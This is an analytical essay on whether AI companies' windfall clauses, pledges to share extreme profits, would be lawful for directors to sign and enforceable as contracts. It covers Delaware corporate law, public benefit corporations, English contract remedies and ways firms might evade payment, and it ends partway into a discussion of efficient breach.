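# AI windfall clauses: legal enforceability and directors' fiduciary duties

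## The proposal and the legal questions it raises

A windfall clause is a promise by an artificial intelligence company to give away a large share of its profits if they ever become extreme. It responds to the worry that if machines come to do most of the work people are now paid for, and a few companies own the machines, income that now goes to workers all over the world could go to those companies' stockholders instead. Governments could tax that income, but a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it. A windfall clause would commit the company by contract to share the money more widely.

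*The Windfall Clause* (2020) sets out the fullest version of the idea. Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They started from the "common good principle" at the end of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a 2019 talk about the project, O'Keefe summarized the principle as saying that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. Such a principle commits nobody to anything in particular, but O'Keefe presented the Windfall Clause as a commitment mechanism, "not just an agreement in principle or a nice gesture".

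The agreement would be between the signatory, which is the AI firm, and the distributor, an outside body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. It matters that the distributor is a party to the contract, because somebody has to be in a position to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues left most of the distributor's design open. They wanted it to spend effectively, be accountable, have legitimacy with the people it serves and be acceptable to the firms. They did not settle whether every country should get an equal share or the money should be distributed per head.

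They also offered their payment schedule as a "proof of concept", expecting a better one to replace it, and wrote that they were "not very confident" that firms ought to adopt the Clause, all things considered. They claimed with some confidence only that US corporate law permits directors to sign such a promise and that contract law would make it binding.

### Why a firm would have to sign early

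A shorter paper with the same title, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), describes the Clause as an "ex ante" commitment, meaning one that takes effect before any individual AI firm has a serious prospect of extreme profits. The timing matters because the expected cost of the promise rises with the firm's chance of a windfall. Promising away a fifth of a windfall costs a firm very little in expectation if its chance of getting one is one in a thousand, but far more if the chance is even. Firms therefore become less likely to sign as they get closer to a windfall, which is why the 2020 report treats the project as urgent.

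Timing also affects what the firm gets in return. The hoped-for benefits are goodwill with customers, easier recruitment of researchers who care about such things, and a lower risk that some government taxes or expropriates the firm. These could begin on the day of signing, while the bill would come decades later, if ever. (The same low expected cost is the core of the authors' defence of directors who sign.)

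O'Keefe and colleagues observed that firms should be less willing to sign a windfall clause the more likely they are to earn a windfall soon, at least if their managers are doing their duty to stockholders. They used this point to reassure firms that signing would not look like a boast. But it also implies that the firms easiest to recruit are the least likely ever to owe anything.

### The Windfall Function

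The Windfall Function is the schedule that sets how much a firm owes based on its profits, meaning its income before income tax. It works like a progressive income tax, except that the brackets are shares of gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy, so they rise as the world gets richer. Profits of roughly 1% of GWP or more count as windfall profits.

The last two columns below convert the brackets into today's dollars, using the World Bank's figure for world GDP in 2025. That figure is $118.35 trillion, according to *Gross Domestic Product for World*, a FRED data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

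| Profits as a share of GWP | Rate on profits inside the bracket | Top of the bracket in 2025 | Total bill for a firm at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $118 billion | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1.18 trillion | $10.7 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $11.8 trillion | $2.14 trillion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | | |

Each rate applies only to the slice of profit inside its bracket. The authors' worked example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they take GWP to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The calculation goes:

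- The first 0.1% of GWP is $268 billion, and the firm owes nothing on it.
- The next 0.9% of GWP is $2.412 trillion. At 1%, the firm owes $24.12 billion.
- That leaves $2.32 trillion of profit above the 1% line. At 20%, the firm owes $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion for the year, a little under 10% of the firm's profits. The $5 trillion figure was chosen for ease of illustration, with no claim that it is likely.

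The 1% rate is close to what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the US corporate tax rate. The total owed rises without jumping at any threshold, so a firm always keeps more by earning more. The small payments in the second bracket let both sides practice while little money is at stake. They also matter legally, because a firm that has been paying for years will find it hard to argue that it never meant the promise to be binding.

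O'Keefe and colleagues listed several variants. A firm could give stock instead of cash, for instance through bonds that convert into stock only once windfall profits arrive. The payment schedule could also be based on the firm's market value, which managers would find harder to push down without upsetting stockholders. The firm might then owe money in a year with no profit, however.

### Today's profits against the 0.1% line

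When *The Windfall Clause* was written, no technology company would have owed anything under its schedule. The paper put the profits of Apple, the most profitable of them in 2018, at about 0.06% of GWP, below the level at which payments begin. It estimated that only the state-owned oil company Saudi Aramco had reached the second bracket, and it found no firm in history that would have reached the third.

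At least one technology company has since passed the 0.1% threshold, which was $118.35 billion for 2025. NVIDIA (2026), the AI chipmaker, reported income before tax of $141.45 billion for the fiscal year that ended on January 25, 2026. It would have owed 1% of the $23.1 billion excess, or $231 million, which is about 0.16% of its pre-tax profit and roughly a hundredth of the $21.4 billion it booked in income tax.

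The figure for the most recent four quarters is much higher. NVIDIA earned $50.4 billion before tax in the quarter to January 2026 and, according to its August 2026 results, another $141.4 billion in the half-year to July. For the quarter to October 25, it reported operating income of $77.5 billion, used here in place of the pre-tax figure. The total is about $269 billion. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecast GWP of $126.3 trillion for 2026, so the firm would owe about $1.4 billion.

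| Firm and period | Profit before tax | Share of GWP | Owed under the Windfall Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, year to January 2025 | $84.0 billion | 0.075% | nothing |
| NVIDIA, year to January 2026 | $141.5 billion | 0.12% | $231 million |
| NVIDIA, four quarters to October 2026 | about $269 billion | 0.21% | about $1.4 billion |
| Hypothetical firm in 2060 | $5 trillion | 1.9% | $488.12 billion |

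NVIDIA's profits would still have to grow about 4.7-fold to reach 1% of GWP, where the serious obligations start, but they nearly tripled as a share of GWP in under two years. The long rehearsal period in the 2020 proposal depends on the assumption that any firm is unlikely to jump quickly from the first bracket to the third. That assumption has held so far, though by a smaller margin than in 2020.

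Applying the clause to a real company also reveals drafting problems that are not apparent in the 2060 example, with its round numbers. One is what counts as profit. NVIDIA's pre-tax income for the year to January 2026 includes $8.9 billion of gains on its stakes in other companies. Without those gains, the bill drops from $231 million to $142 million. Another is how to measure the world economy. The figures above convert each country's output at market exchange rates. The IMF also publishes a total at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, and for 2025 that total is $210.3 trillion. On that measure the threshold is $210 billion and NVIDIA owes nothing for the year. O'Keefe and colleagues expected that a contract could resolve such ambiguities, for example by naming the World Bank's estimate, and that seems right. But the contract does have to specify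 these definitions, because in the higher brackets the same choices would move hundreds of billions of dollars.

It is also unclear whether the Clause is meant for firms like NVIDIA. The proposal is aimed at firms that build or use AI systems capable of generating a windfall, or that try to. NVIDIA builds AI models, but it earns most of its money from selling hardware to companies that run data centres. If the extreme profits of AI go to suppliers like this, a Clause signed only by model developers would not cover those profits.

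### The legal terms

Because directors manage other people's money, they owe a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty in the interests of the corporation and its stockholders. A promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars seems at first to be a clear violation of that duty.

Courts, however, rarely ask whether a business decision was a good one. Under the *business judgment rule*, they will not second-guess directors who informed themselves, had no personal stake in the matter and acted in good faith, even if the decision turns out terribly. O'Keefe and colleagues focused on ordinary for-profit corporations and on the law of Delaware, where a large plurality of major American corporations are incorporated.

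Some AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have chosen another form, the *public benefit corporation* (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company with stockholders, but its directors must balance the stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people affected by the company's conduct. This makes a large gift easier for directors to justify, but does not require them to make one of any particular size.

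The remaining distinction is between a *binding contract* and an *announced intention*. If a firm breaks a contract, the other party can sue for money or an order to perform. If a chief executive announces that the company will share its wealth with the world and the board later changes its mind, usually nobody has a claim. Philanthropy has examples of both. Technology entrepreneurs who sign the Founders Pledge make a binding promise to give a percentage of what they make from selling their shares, while billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge make a non-binding statement that they will donate more than half of their wealth. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a doctrine called promissory estoppel can make some promises binding without any exchange.

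### Three separate questions

People who ask whether a windfall clause is "legally sound" or "enforceable" can mean any of three things.

Whether directors may sign a windfall clause is a question of corporate law, and the dispute is between stockholders and directors. It would typically arise in a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the corporation's behalf and argues that the directors were not entitled to promise away its money.

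If the firm doesn't pay, the dispute is between the distributor and the firm, and contract law governs it. The distributor has to show that the promise is binding, that the firm has broken it, and that a court should order a worthwhile remedy. Even if the directors were entitled to sign the clause, it may be too vague to enforce, or nobody may have standing to sue.

*Would the firm pay?* Courts do not decide this question. A firm may keep a promise it could legally have escaped, because its employees or its government would punish it for refusing. It may also refuse to pay under an enforceable contract, if a decade of litigation costs less than the debt. In the 2060 example, each year of delay is worth $488 billion, which gives the firm good reason to hold out.

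O'Keefe and colleagues gave most of their legal analysis to directors' authority to sign and to whether the promise would bind. They also recognized the third problem, that a firm with windfall profits would by definition be one of the most powerful actors in the world and might beat every legal challenge, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They concede in the 2019 paper that the Clause probably cannot, on its own, stop a firm from deliberately flouting its legal commitments.

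When a moderator pressed this point in the 2019 talk, O'Keefe answered in part that the Clause should be set up in a country with good rule of law and enough police to enforce it. O'Keefe did not expect the project to settle the matter, and added a complication that is new to contract law. If the firm's power comes from a very capable AI system, whether the firm obeys a court may depend on who inside the company has the authority to tell that system what to do.

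## Corporate law: may directors sign and honour the pledge?

A stockholder can challenge a windfall clause when the directors sign it or when the firm has to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that both challenges would probably fail under Delaware law. Their defence of signing works well when a windfall is very unlikely, but weakens as the chance rises. Their defence of paying depends less on the odds because it relies mostly on time limits and the distributor's rights.

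### The argument for letting directors sign

Early corporate boards had no power to make charitable gifts, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 122*, a page from an online law textbook. Section 122(9) of the Delaware Code now gives every corporation the power to make donations "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes". But directors can still breach their duties by misusing a power the corporation has.

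Under the business judgment rule, courts have upheld corporate gifts on the theory that giving benefits the company, for example through goodwill, even when the benefit is intangible or uncertain. O'Keefe and colleagues found only a handful of modern challenges to corporate philanthropy in the United States, and no court had struck down the gift in any of them.

Delaware courts apparently also require the amount of a gift to be reasonable. As a guide, they use the federal limit on corporate tax deductions for charitable giving, which is 10% of annual taxable income. The closest precedent is *Sullivan v. Hammer*, in which stockholders of Occidental Petroleum challenged the company's funding of a museum for the art collection of its chairman, Armand Hammer. The parties disagreed about whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or between 15% and 17%. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's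 business court, found it "within the range of reasonableness" without choosing a figure, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision. The case is fairly thin authority because the judge was approving a settlement, which mostly means deciding whether stockholders got a fair deal for giving up doubtful claims.

A firm with windfall profits could easily owe more than 10% of its income under the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that assessing the pledge by that figure relies on hindsight. The business judgment rule exists partly because directors would avoid worthwhile risks if courts judged them by results. So a court should consider the expected present cost on the day of signing, meaning the possible payments weighted by probability and discounted for time.

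The hindsight problem is also smaller than it first looks. Under the illustrative Windfall Function, the firm in the 2060 example pays 9.8% of its pre-tax profit. The bill passes 10% only once profits exceed about 1.9% of GWP, and it reaches 17%, the top of the disputed range in *Hammer*, at about 6.4%. (Pre-tax profit, taxable income and net income are different measures, so this comparison is rough.)

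The authors' main analogy is to stock options. In 2005 Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, a large block of options. Earlier that year investors had valued the whole company at about $100 million. Zuckerberg exercised the options in 2012 and 2013 for a pre-tax gain of more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay for the chief executive of a $100 million company. Nobody thinks the size of the gain makes the grant unlawful, because the options were worth little when the board approved them.

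A windfall clause is like an employee stock option in one important way, since both become expensive only if the company does extremely well. But a company grants options in return for an employee's work, and its board can value them by standard methods. In return for a windfall clause, it gets goodwill and political safety, and there is no accepted way to estimate the probability that a given firm will earn 1% of gross world product.

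### What the promise costs on the day of signing

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the expected cost. They assumed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion (in 2010 dollars) for 2060 and for every year after. They discounted at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms.

To discount, they multiplied by 0.9 for each year that passes before a payment:

1% × $488.12 billion × 0.9^41 ÷ 0.1 = $649 million

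The standard method is to divide by 1.1 for each year. Multiplying by 0.9 is the same as dividing by 1.111, so the authors in effect used a rate of 11.1%, and over four decades the difference adds up. The standard method gives:

1% × $488.12 billion ÷ (0.1 × 1.1^40) = $1.08 billion

The correction matters little for the legal argument. The authors compared their figure with the giving of Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, which gave $414 million in 2010 dollars. The Clause would cost about 1.6 times that amount by their arithmetic and 2.6 times by the standard method. Both comparisons overstate the Clause's relative cost because they set a permanent commitment against a single year of donations. At a 10% rate, $1.08 billion today is equivalent to about $108 million a year forever, an amount a large technology company could defend without much trouble.

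The odds and the date matter far more. The table keeps the payment at $488.12 billion a year and uses the standard method throughout.

| Chance of a windfall | Years until first payment | Discount rate | Expected present cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | 10% | $1.08 billion |
| 1% | 41 | 7% | $4.7 billion |
| 10% | 41 | 10% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | $20.7 billion |
| 10% | 10 | 10% | $207 billion |

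These inputs are illustrative. The last row describes a board that believes it has a serious chance of a windfall fairly soon, and is not a forecast for any real company. The promise costs that board 192 times as much as in the first row, more because of the earlier date than the higher probability.

A cost of $207 billion is equivalent to $20.7 billion a year forever. That is about 15% of NVIDIA's pre-tax income for the year to January 2026, even before adjusting for inflation since 2010, so the expected cost would exceed the 10% guide for a firm as profitable as NVIDIA. The board of such a firm could not rely on the "cheap in expectation" defence. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for this case, writing that agreeing to the Clause would not breach directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent".

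A high expected cost alone doesn't make signing unlawful. The business judgment rule protects directors who misjudge the odds in good faith, and carelessness breaches their duty only if it amounts to gross negligence. A board might commission forecasts, see the $207 billion figure and sign because it expects governments to tax or seize far more from a firm that has promised nothing. That board is probably safer from liability than one that signs a $1 billion promise without discussing it.

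The reasonableness test could limit this reply, because that test does consider the amount. If a court treats the Clause as a gift, careful deliberation may not be enough. Evidence of benefits on a similar scale to the cost would also help, but there is little. In one study, firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. An AI company would save a great deal if signing had that effect on its researchers' pay, but a difference between firms in general is weak evidence for the effect of one promise by one firm.

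### Cases against purposes other than profit

The defence so far assumes that directors sign because they think the pledge will benefit the company. Many supporters of a windfall clause care about it because it would benefit everyone else. Directors who state that motive too plainly face an older line of adverse cases.

In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and wanted to spend the money on expansion and cheaper cars, partly to spread the benefits of the business among workers and the public. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the company, sued, and the Michigan Supreme Court ordered a dividend of about $19 million. The court accepted incidental humanitarian spending but rejected "a general purpose and plan to benefit mankind at the expense of others", which comes uncomfortably close to describing a windfall clause. But it refused to stop Ford's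 factory expansion, because judges are not business experts. The case is also from Michigan and more than a century old.

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is harder to dismiss because a Delaware court decided it. The controlling stockholders of the classified-ads site craigslist wanted to preserve its culture of public service. To limit the influence of eBay, which owned about 28%, they adopted a poison pill, a device that dilutes anyone who buys too many shares. The Court of Chancery struck the pill down, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation cannot defend a policy that openly aims not to maximize the company's value for its stockholders. The court was reviewing a measure aimed at another stockholder, under a stricter test than the business judgment rule, and did not decide whether a company may give money away. Still, the opinion suggests that the reasons a board records will matter.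 A court can defer to business reasons such as recruitment, reputation and political risk, but minutes that mention only duties to humanity would be the best evidence for the board's opponents.

Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), directors who decide to sell control of a company must seek the best price reasonably available, and they can't accept less to benefit someone other than the stockholders. *Revlon* therefore has little to do with signing a windfall clause in the ordinary course of business, but it could matter if the company is later sold. If one bidder offered to keep the firm's promises and another offered more money, the directors of an ordinary corporation would be under heavy pressure to accept the higher offer. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis making the same point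 about Twitter, saying that Elon Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, whatever they thought of him.

### When directors or founders control the recipient

This deference depends on the directors being disinterested. Courts apply the business judgment rule to boards without conflicts and progressively stricter tests to boards with potential or actual ones, as Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains. The strictest test is *entire fairness*, which requires the directors to prove that both the process and the price were fair. A gift would be very hard to defend on that test, because the company receives no payment for it.

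Whether a pledge creates a conflict depends on who the distributor is. O'Keefe and colleagues report that courts have not treated a seat on a charity's board as a personal benefit to a director, and tolerate gifts to executives' "pet charities". But Delaware courts have found that a corporate manager who works for a nonprofit lacks independence from its major donors, so a director who draws a salary from the distributor would probably lose the rule's protection.

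A recent Delaware Supreme Court decision also helps directors. It applied the business judgment rule to a company's move to Nevada, where the law makes stockholder suits harder. According to the law firm Morris James (2026), the court held that, on the facts alleged, the move gave the company's controller no "material, non-ratable benefit", meaning a significant one that the other stockholders didn't share. By that standard, a founder's prestige from a windfall clause looks too vague to count as a conflict. Control over a fund that might receive hundreds of billions of dollars a year is much more concrete, and the museum in *Hammer* is a poor guide to how a court would treat it.

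Delaware's 2025 changes to section 144 of its corporate code matter here mainly when a director has a conflict of interest. The section covers deals in which a director stands on both sides or gets a benefit that stockholders don't share, according to the law firm Klehr. That probably includes a promise to a foundation that the chief executive controls, but not a promise to an independent distributor. The new section offers a safe harbour for a conflicted promise if disinterested directors who know the material facts approve it. If most of the board is conflicted, a committee of disinterested directors must approve it, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy. Meeting these conditions blocks both damages and court orders based on the conflict, as Open Casebook notes in its commentary on the section. The changes also apply to earlier transactions, except where a case was already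 pending on February 17, 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

So the amendments make a founder-controlled pledge easier to protect. They also leave the firm with a distributor that may not want to sue it.

### When the payment falls due

Suppose the directors signed lawfully and the windfall arrives. The firm now owes $488 billion for the year, which no board could give away on its own initiative. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility in a footnote that paying might be unlawful even though signing was lawful.

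They see two ways out. Either directors can never contract to do something that might later breach their duties, however unlikely that is, or a payment is lawful if it results from a judgment that was reasonable when the directors made it. They choose the second, because directors constantly make bets on expected value and some of those bets will turn out badly. This seems right. By the time payment is due it is no longer a gift but a debt, and the directors' choice is between paying it and being sued for it. (They might still ask whether breaking the contract would be cheaper, which is a question about contract remedies.)

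A stockholder could nevertheless ask the Court of Chancery for an injunction to stop the payment. The stockholder would have to win on the merits, show irreparable harm, and persuade the court that the balance of fairness favours an injunction. Financial loss is not normally irreparable, since damages can compensate for it, but Delaware courts appear to treat any threatened breach of fiduciary duty as irreparable harm. The argument against an injunction is therefore that it would unfairly take away the contractual rights of the distributor, an innocent third party, which courts very rarely do.

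Their main example is a 2012 case over the sale of the pipeline company El Paso to Kinder Morgan. The court thought the stockholders would probably prove a breach of duty and suffer irreparable harm. It still refused to let El Paso seek other buyers in violation of the merger agreement while holding Kinder Morgan to the deal, because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to those terms. Their exception is *Revlon*, where the court blocked a friendly bidder's cancellation fee and its contractual option to buy valuable assets, apparently because it regarded that bidder as part of the plan to shut out a rival. *Paramount v. QVC* (1994) is a second exception. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a buyer could not rely on contract rights it had obtained from a board that was breaching its duties.

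The comparison with El Paso is weaker than it looks. The court relied on the stockholders' power to vote the merger down, but stockholders get no vote on a payment under a windfall clause. Kinder Morgan was also paying for what it received, and courts of equity traditionally protect an innocent buyer of property sold in breach of trust more than someone who received it as a gift. A distributor that had accepted real obligations in return for the promise would look more like a buyer. It would also help if the distributor had played no part in any misconduct when the directors signed, which is another reason to keep it independent of the founders.

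Time limits provide stronger protection. Delaware courts generally allow three years to bring a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, and the period starts at the wrongful act even if the stockholder doesn't know about it. *Kahn v. Seaboard* rejected the argument that each payment under a contract is a new wrong. In 1986 Seaboard signed a ten-year contract to charter seven of its ships, allegedly on terms that favoured its controlling stockholder. The plaintiffs sued in 1990 and argued that the wrong was still going on. The court held that payments under the contract were "legal obligations, not wrongs", and that any wrong had happened when the company took on the obligation.

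On that reasoning, a stockholder must challenge a windfall clause within three years of signing, when the expected cost is probably at its lowest. That deadline would pass decades before the 2060 payment fell due. Delaware also requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the challenged decision. The plaintiff must first ask the board to sue, or show that the directors are too conflicted for asking to be worthwhile. Open Casebook's *Shareholder Litigation* calls it nearly impossible to challenge a board that has refused such a request.

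But the limit protects only the original decision. If the board later amends the Clause, renews it or pays more than the firm owes, that new decision starts a new three-year period. Time limits also generally bar claims, not defences, so a firm that wanted to escape the Clause might argue, when the distributor sued, that its directors had no right to sign. A court should be reluctant to accept this defence, because the firm would be relying on its own directors' misconduct against an innocent party.

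### How public benefit status changes the answer

Because a PBC's directors have to balance stockholders' returns against other interests, they don't need to show that a windfall clause pays for itself. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they satisfy their duties if the decision was informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. This seems to leave little room for a separate test of whether a gift was reasonable, and it makes *Dodge* and *eBay* much weaker objections to the clause. Owning company stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

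Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed to go public, names its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A stockholder could object that giving away cash is not developing AI responsibly. Anthropic's directors could answer that the company must also weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects, including those who lose their income to AI.

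The company's voting structure further protects the directors. A trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company will generally elect a majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Stockholders who disliked a pledge could not vote the board out and would have to sue.

Under section 367, plaintiffs who want to enforce the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, the minimum stake would be $20 billion while it is private and $2 million once it lists. Anthropic has applied to list on Nasdaq, which would allow far more stockholders to sue, though they would face a standard that is very forgiving to directors. The restriction covers only suits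 about balancing, so a stockholder who alleged that directors had enriched themselves would presumably proceed under the ordinary rules.

Directors who get the balance wrong are unlikely to have to pay damages personally. If they have no conflict of interest, this failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the provisions that shield directors from damages, unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

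The same leniency protects a board that pledges nothing. The statute sets no minimum for the public's share, and directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries of the public benefit, who therefore can't sue to demand a pledge. A stockholder with a large enough stake could sue, but would have to show that no sensible person would have declined to pledge a fifth of a hypothetical windfall. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

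Not every company that might earn a windfall is a PBC. NVIDIA is an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors would have to rely on the full business judgment argument.

### England and China

English law is at least as permissive as Delaware's about signing. Directors must act in the way they honestly believe will promote the company's success, and courts intervene only if directors act in bad faith or make a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable director could have made it. On that basis, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis posted on an online forum, concludes that signing is very unlikely to breach directors' duties, although it finds serious problems with English contract law.

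O'Keefe and colleagues also looked briefly at China, whose Company Law, as of 2020, told companies to "bear social responsibilities". They read this as encouraging some corporate philanthropy rather than imposing an enforceable duty, and stressed that none of them was an expert in Chinese law.

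## Contract law: can the firm be made to pay?

A distributor that sues for its share of profits the firm has already earned would probably win. Its claim is much weaker if the firm sells or moves the technology before the profits arrive, because the distributor must then prove the value of a windfall that hasn't happened. Even a strong claim doesn't guarantee payment, since a firm that owes hundreds of billions of dollars can gain a lot from a small chance of avoiding payment.

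### Why the promise binds

A contract normally needs *consideration*, meaning that each side gives something in exchange for what it gets. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor could promise to publicize the firm's philanthropy and set up charitable programmes. That would make the Clause an ordinary contract, even if the exchange weren't equal.

If the distributor gives nothing in return, the fallback is promissory estoppel. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* is a summary of American contract law that courts often follow but don't have to. Its section 90 makes a promise binding if the promisor should expect others to act on it, they do act on it, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. Under section 90(2), a promise to donate to a charity binds without proof that anyone relied on it. In one of the Restatement's examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five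 annual instalments and dies after paying two. The university has continued its fund-raising campaign, which is enough to bind the donor's estate.

California and New York still require actual reliance. O'Keefe and colleagues think a distributor would meet this test by setting itself up to receive the money, or by persuading other firms to sign. That is plausible, but a claim based on reliance may be worth less, because Section 90 lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires". A judge might order the firm to repay only the distributor's set-up costs, rather than pay $488 billion. According to the Restatement's commentary, courts don't consider partial enforcement for charitable promises, which supports a claim for the full amount, though the commentary's example involves a far smaller sum. Giving the distributor real duties would be safer, and would also help it if a stockholder sued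 to stop the payment.

Consideration is even more important in England, where promissory estoppel can defeat a claim but not support one. A firm can make a promise of a gift binding by signing a deed, a formal document that needs no consideration, but English courts won't order specific performance of such a promise. *England & Wales & Windfalls* therefore recommends using both a deed and consideration. The consideration can be trivial, since an English court once accepted three discarded chocolate wrappers.

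The same post advises against O'Keefe and colleagues' suggestion of using publicity as the consideration. If several firms prominently advertised that they had signed, the competition authority might treat this as a signal to rivals to compete less, in which case the agreements would be void. The post considers this unlikely, but the distributor could easily offer something else, such as help with the firm's other grants.

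### Suing before the windfall arrives

John Bridge's *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* and its follow-up posts contain the most detailed criticism of the Clause's enforceability. Bridge, then a law student, planned to cover seven jurisdictions but analysed remedies only under English law, and shelved the project in 2023. The main argument is that a promise can be binding and still leave the distributor without a useful remedy.

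English courts award damages to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. Under *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), damages cover only losses that both parties had in mind when they signed, and a later case requires the loss to be "not unlikely". If the loss depends on something that might have happened, the judge estimates the chance that it would have, but ignores a chance that amounts to "remote speculation".

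Will Greenman, commenting on Bridge's introduction, gave an example of how a firm could avoid the Clause. A shareholder privately believes that one of the firm's units has a 30% chance of producing a windfall soon. The firm sells the unit to a company that hasn't signed the Clause and that pays in its own shares. The firm then distributes those shares to its shareholders, who can still profit from the technology.

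Suppose the windfall payment for one year would have been $488 billion. If the chance of receiving it was 30%, the distributor has lost a chance worth about $146 billion. A judge who put the chance at 1% would award $4.9 billion, and one who thought it too speculative would award nothing. The distributor would also have to prove its case from technical records and internal messages that the firm controls.

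The alternative is specific performance. English judges can refuse it if damages are adequate, which is an obvious argument when the promise is to pay money. They also won't order a firm to break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith. So a buyer who didn't know that the sale defeated the Clause could keep the technology, and the distributor would be left with a claim for damages. (A sham company set up to avoid the order would get no such protection.)

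These problems mostly disappear once the firm has booked the profits. Bridge accepts that a judge is unlikely to doubt a windfall that has already happened, but rules out suing for a debt because the amount will always be too speculative. That seems wrong once the firm has closed its accounts for the year, because the Windfall Function then fixes the sum and the distributor is claiming a known amount rather than an estimate of its loss.

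### Repairs to the contract

Bridge proposes several fixes but doubts that any is foolproof. One is for the parties to agree in advance on a panel of experts to value the lost chance of a windfall. Courts rarely set aside such valuations. But the firm would push for sceptics on the panel, and experts disagree so much about AI progress that the result would depend heavily on who was chosen. The firm would also know more about its own prospects than the panel did.

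The contract could also state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic prospect, which might stop the firm from arguing the opposite in court. Bridge thinks an English court would more likely than not strike this out as a *penalty*, a term that punishes a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. This is debatable, since the statement doesn't set a sum and most penalty cases involve terms that do.

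The statement has a more serious drawback under corporate law, because it undermines the directors' defence that the promise was cheap when they signed it. The firm's agreement in the contract that a windfall was realistic would be very strong evidence for a stockholder challenging the Clause.

Paying in shares looks more promising. English courts treat some shares as unique, so a distributor entitled to a special class of them would have a better chance of specific performance. But directors often can't create a new class without shareholders' approval. English companies generally need 75% of the shareholder vote, and a Delaware corporation has to amend its charter, which also requires stockholders' consent. And if the firm had already sold the technology and paid out the proceeds, the distributor would receive shares in a company with few assets left.

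### Avoiding the debt altogether

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss three ways a firm could avoid its obligations. The easiest to block is paying the profits out as dividends before meeting them. Dividends don't reduce profit as the Clause measures it, and Delaware companies may pay them only from a surplus that takes account of their debts. Greenman suggested a variant in which the firm buys assets from its stockholders at inflated prices. Bridge replied that stockholders are unlikely to own anything worth that much, so the bad faith would be obvious.

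Moving profits to related companies is harder to stop. The Clause could bind the parent company and add up the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. But a sister company with the same owners is not a subsidiary. *England & Wales & Windfalls* describes a firm that transfers its AI to such a company and licenses it back at a price that wipes out the firm's profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the Clause could cover all affiliates. They add that these transfers might be fraudulent conveyances, which put assets out of creditors' reach, or might breach the duty to perform contracts in good faith. American law implies that duty into contracts, but English courts are reluctant to do so and sometimes read even an express good-faith clause narrowly. In one encouraging English precedent from 2007, the High Court used such a clause to prevent an early property sale that would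 have cost the other party its commission.

Their answer on early sales is the least convincing. They argue that the sale price counts as profit, so the Clause takes its share of the price instead of a share of later earnings. Directors who accepted less than the technology was worth to the firm would breach their duties. This works if the Clause takes the same percentage of every dollar, but the illustrative Windfall Function is progressive.

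Suppose GWP is $120 trillion and a technology has a 10% chance of earning $11 trillion in a single year and otherwise earns nothing. If the firm keeps it and succeeds, it owes:

1% × ($1.2 trillion − $0.12 trillion) + 20% × ($11 trillion − $1.2 trillion) = $1.97 trillion

The expected payment is a tenth of that, or $197 billion. If the firm instead sells the technology in advance for its expected earnings of $1.1 trillion, the price falls below 1% of GWP and the firm owes only $9.8 billion. The sale wipes out 95% of what the distributor could expect, and the buyer and seller can share the savings. (The example ignores discounting and assumes the firm has no other profits.)

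A better contract would forbid the firm to transfer important AI assets unless the buyer also took on the Clause. It would also require advance notice, because a firm can transfer software rights faster than a distributor can get an injunction. *England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests a day's notice for some transfers, but predicts that firms will resist unless the distributor promises confidentiality, since the notice could reveal a merger.

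### When refusing is cheaper than paying

A firm that can't find a loophole may still refuse to pay because it expects breaking the contract to cost less than performing it. This is called *efficient breach*. Bridge argues that a rational developer would usually choose it, and the 2060 example shows why.

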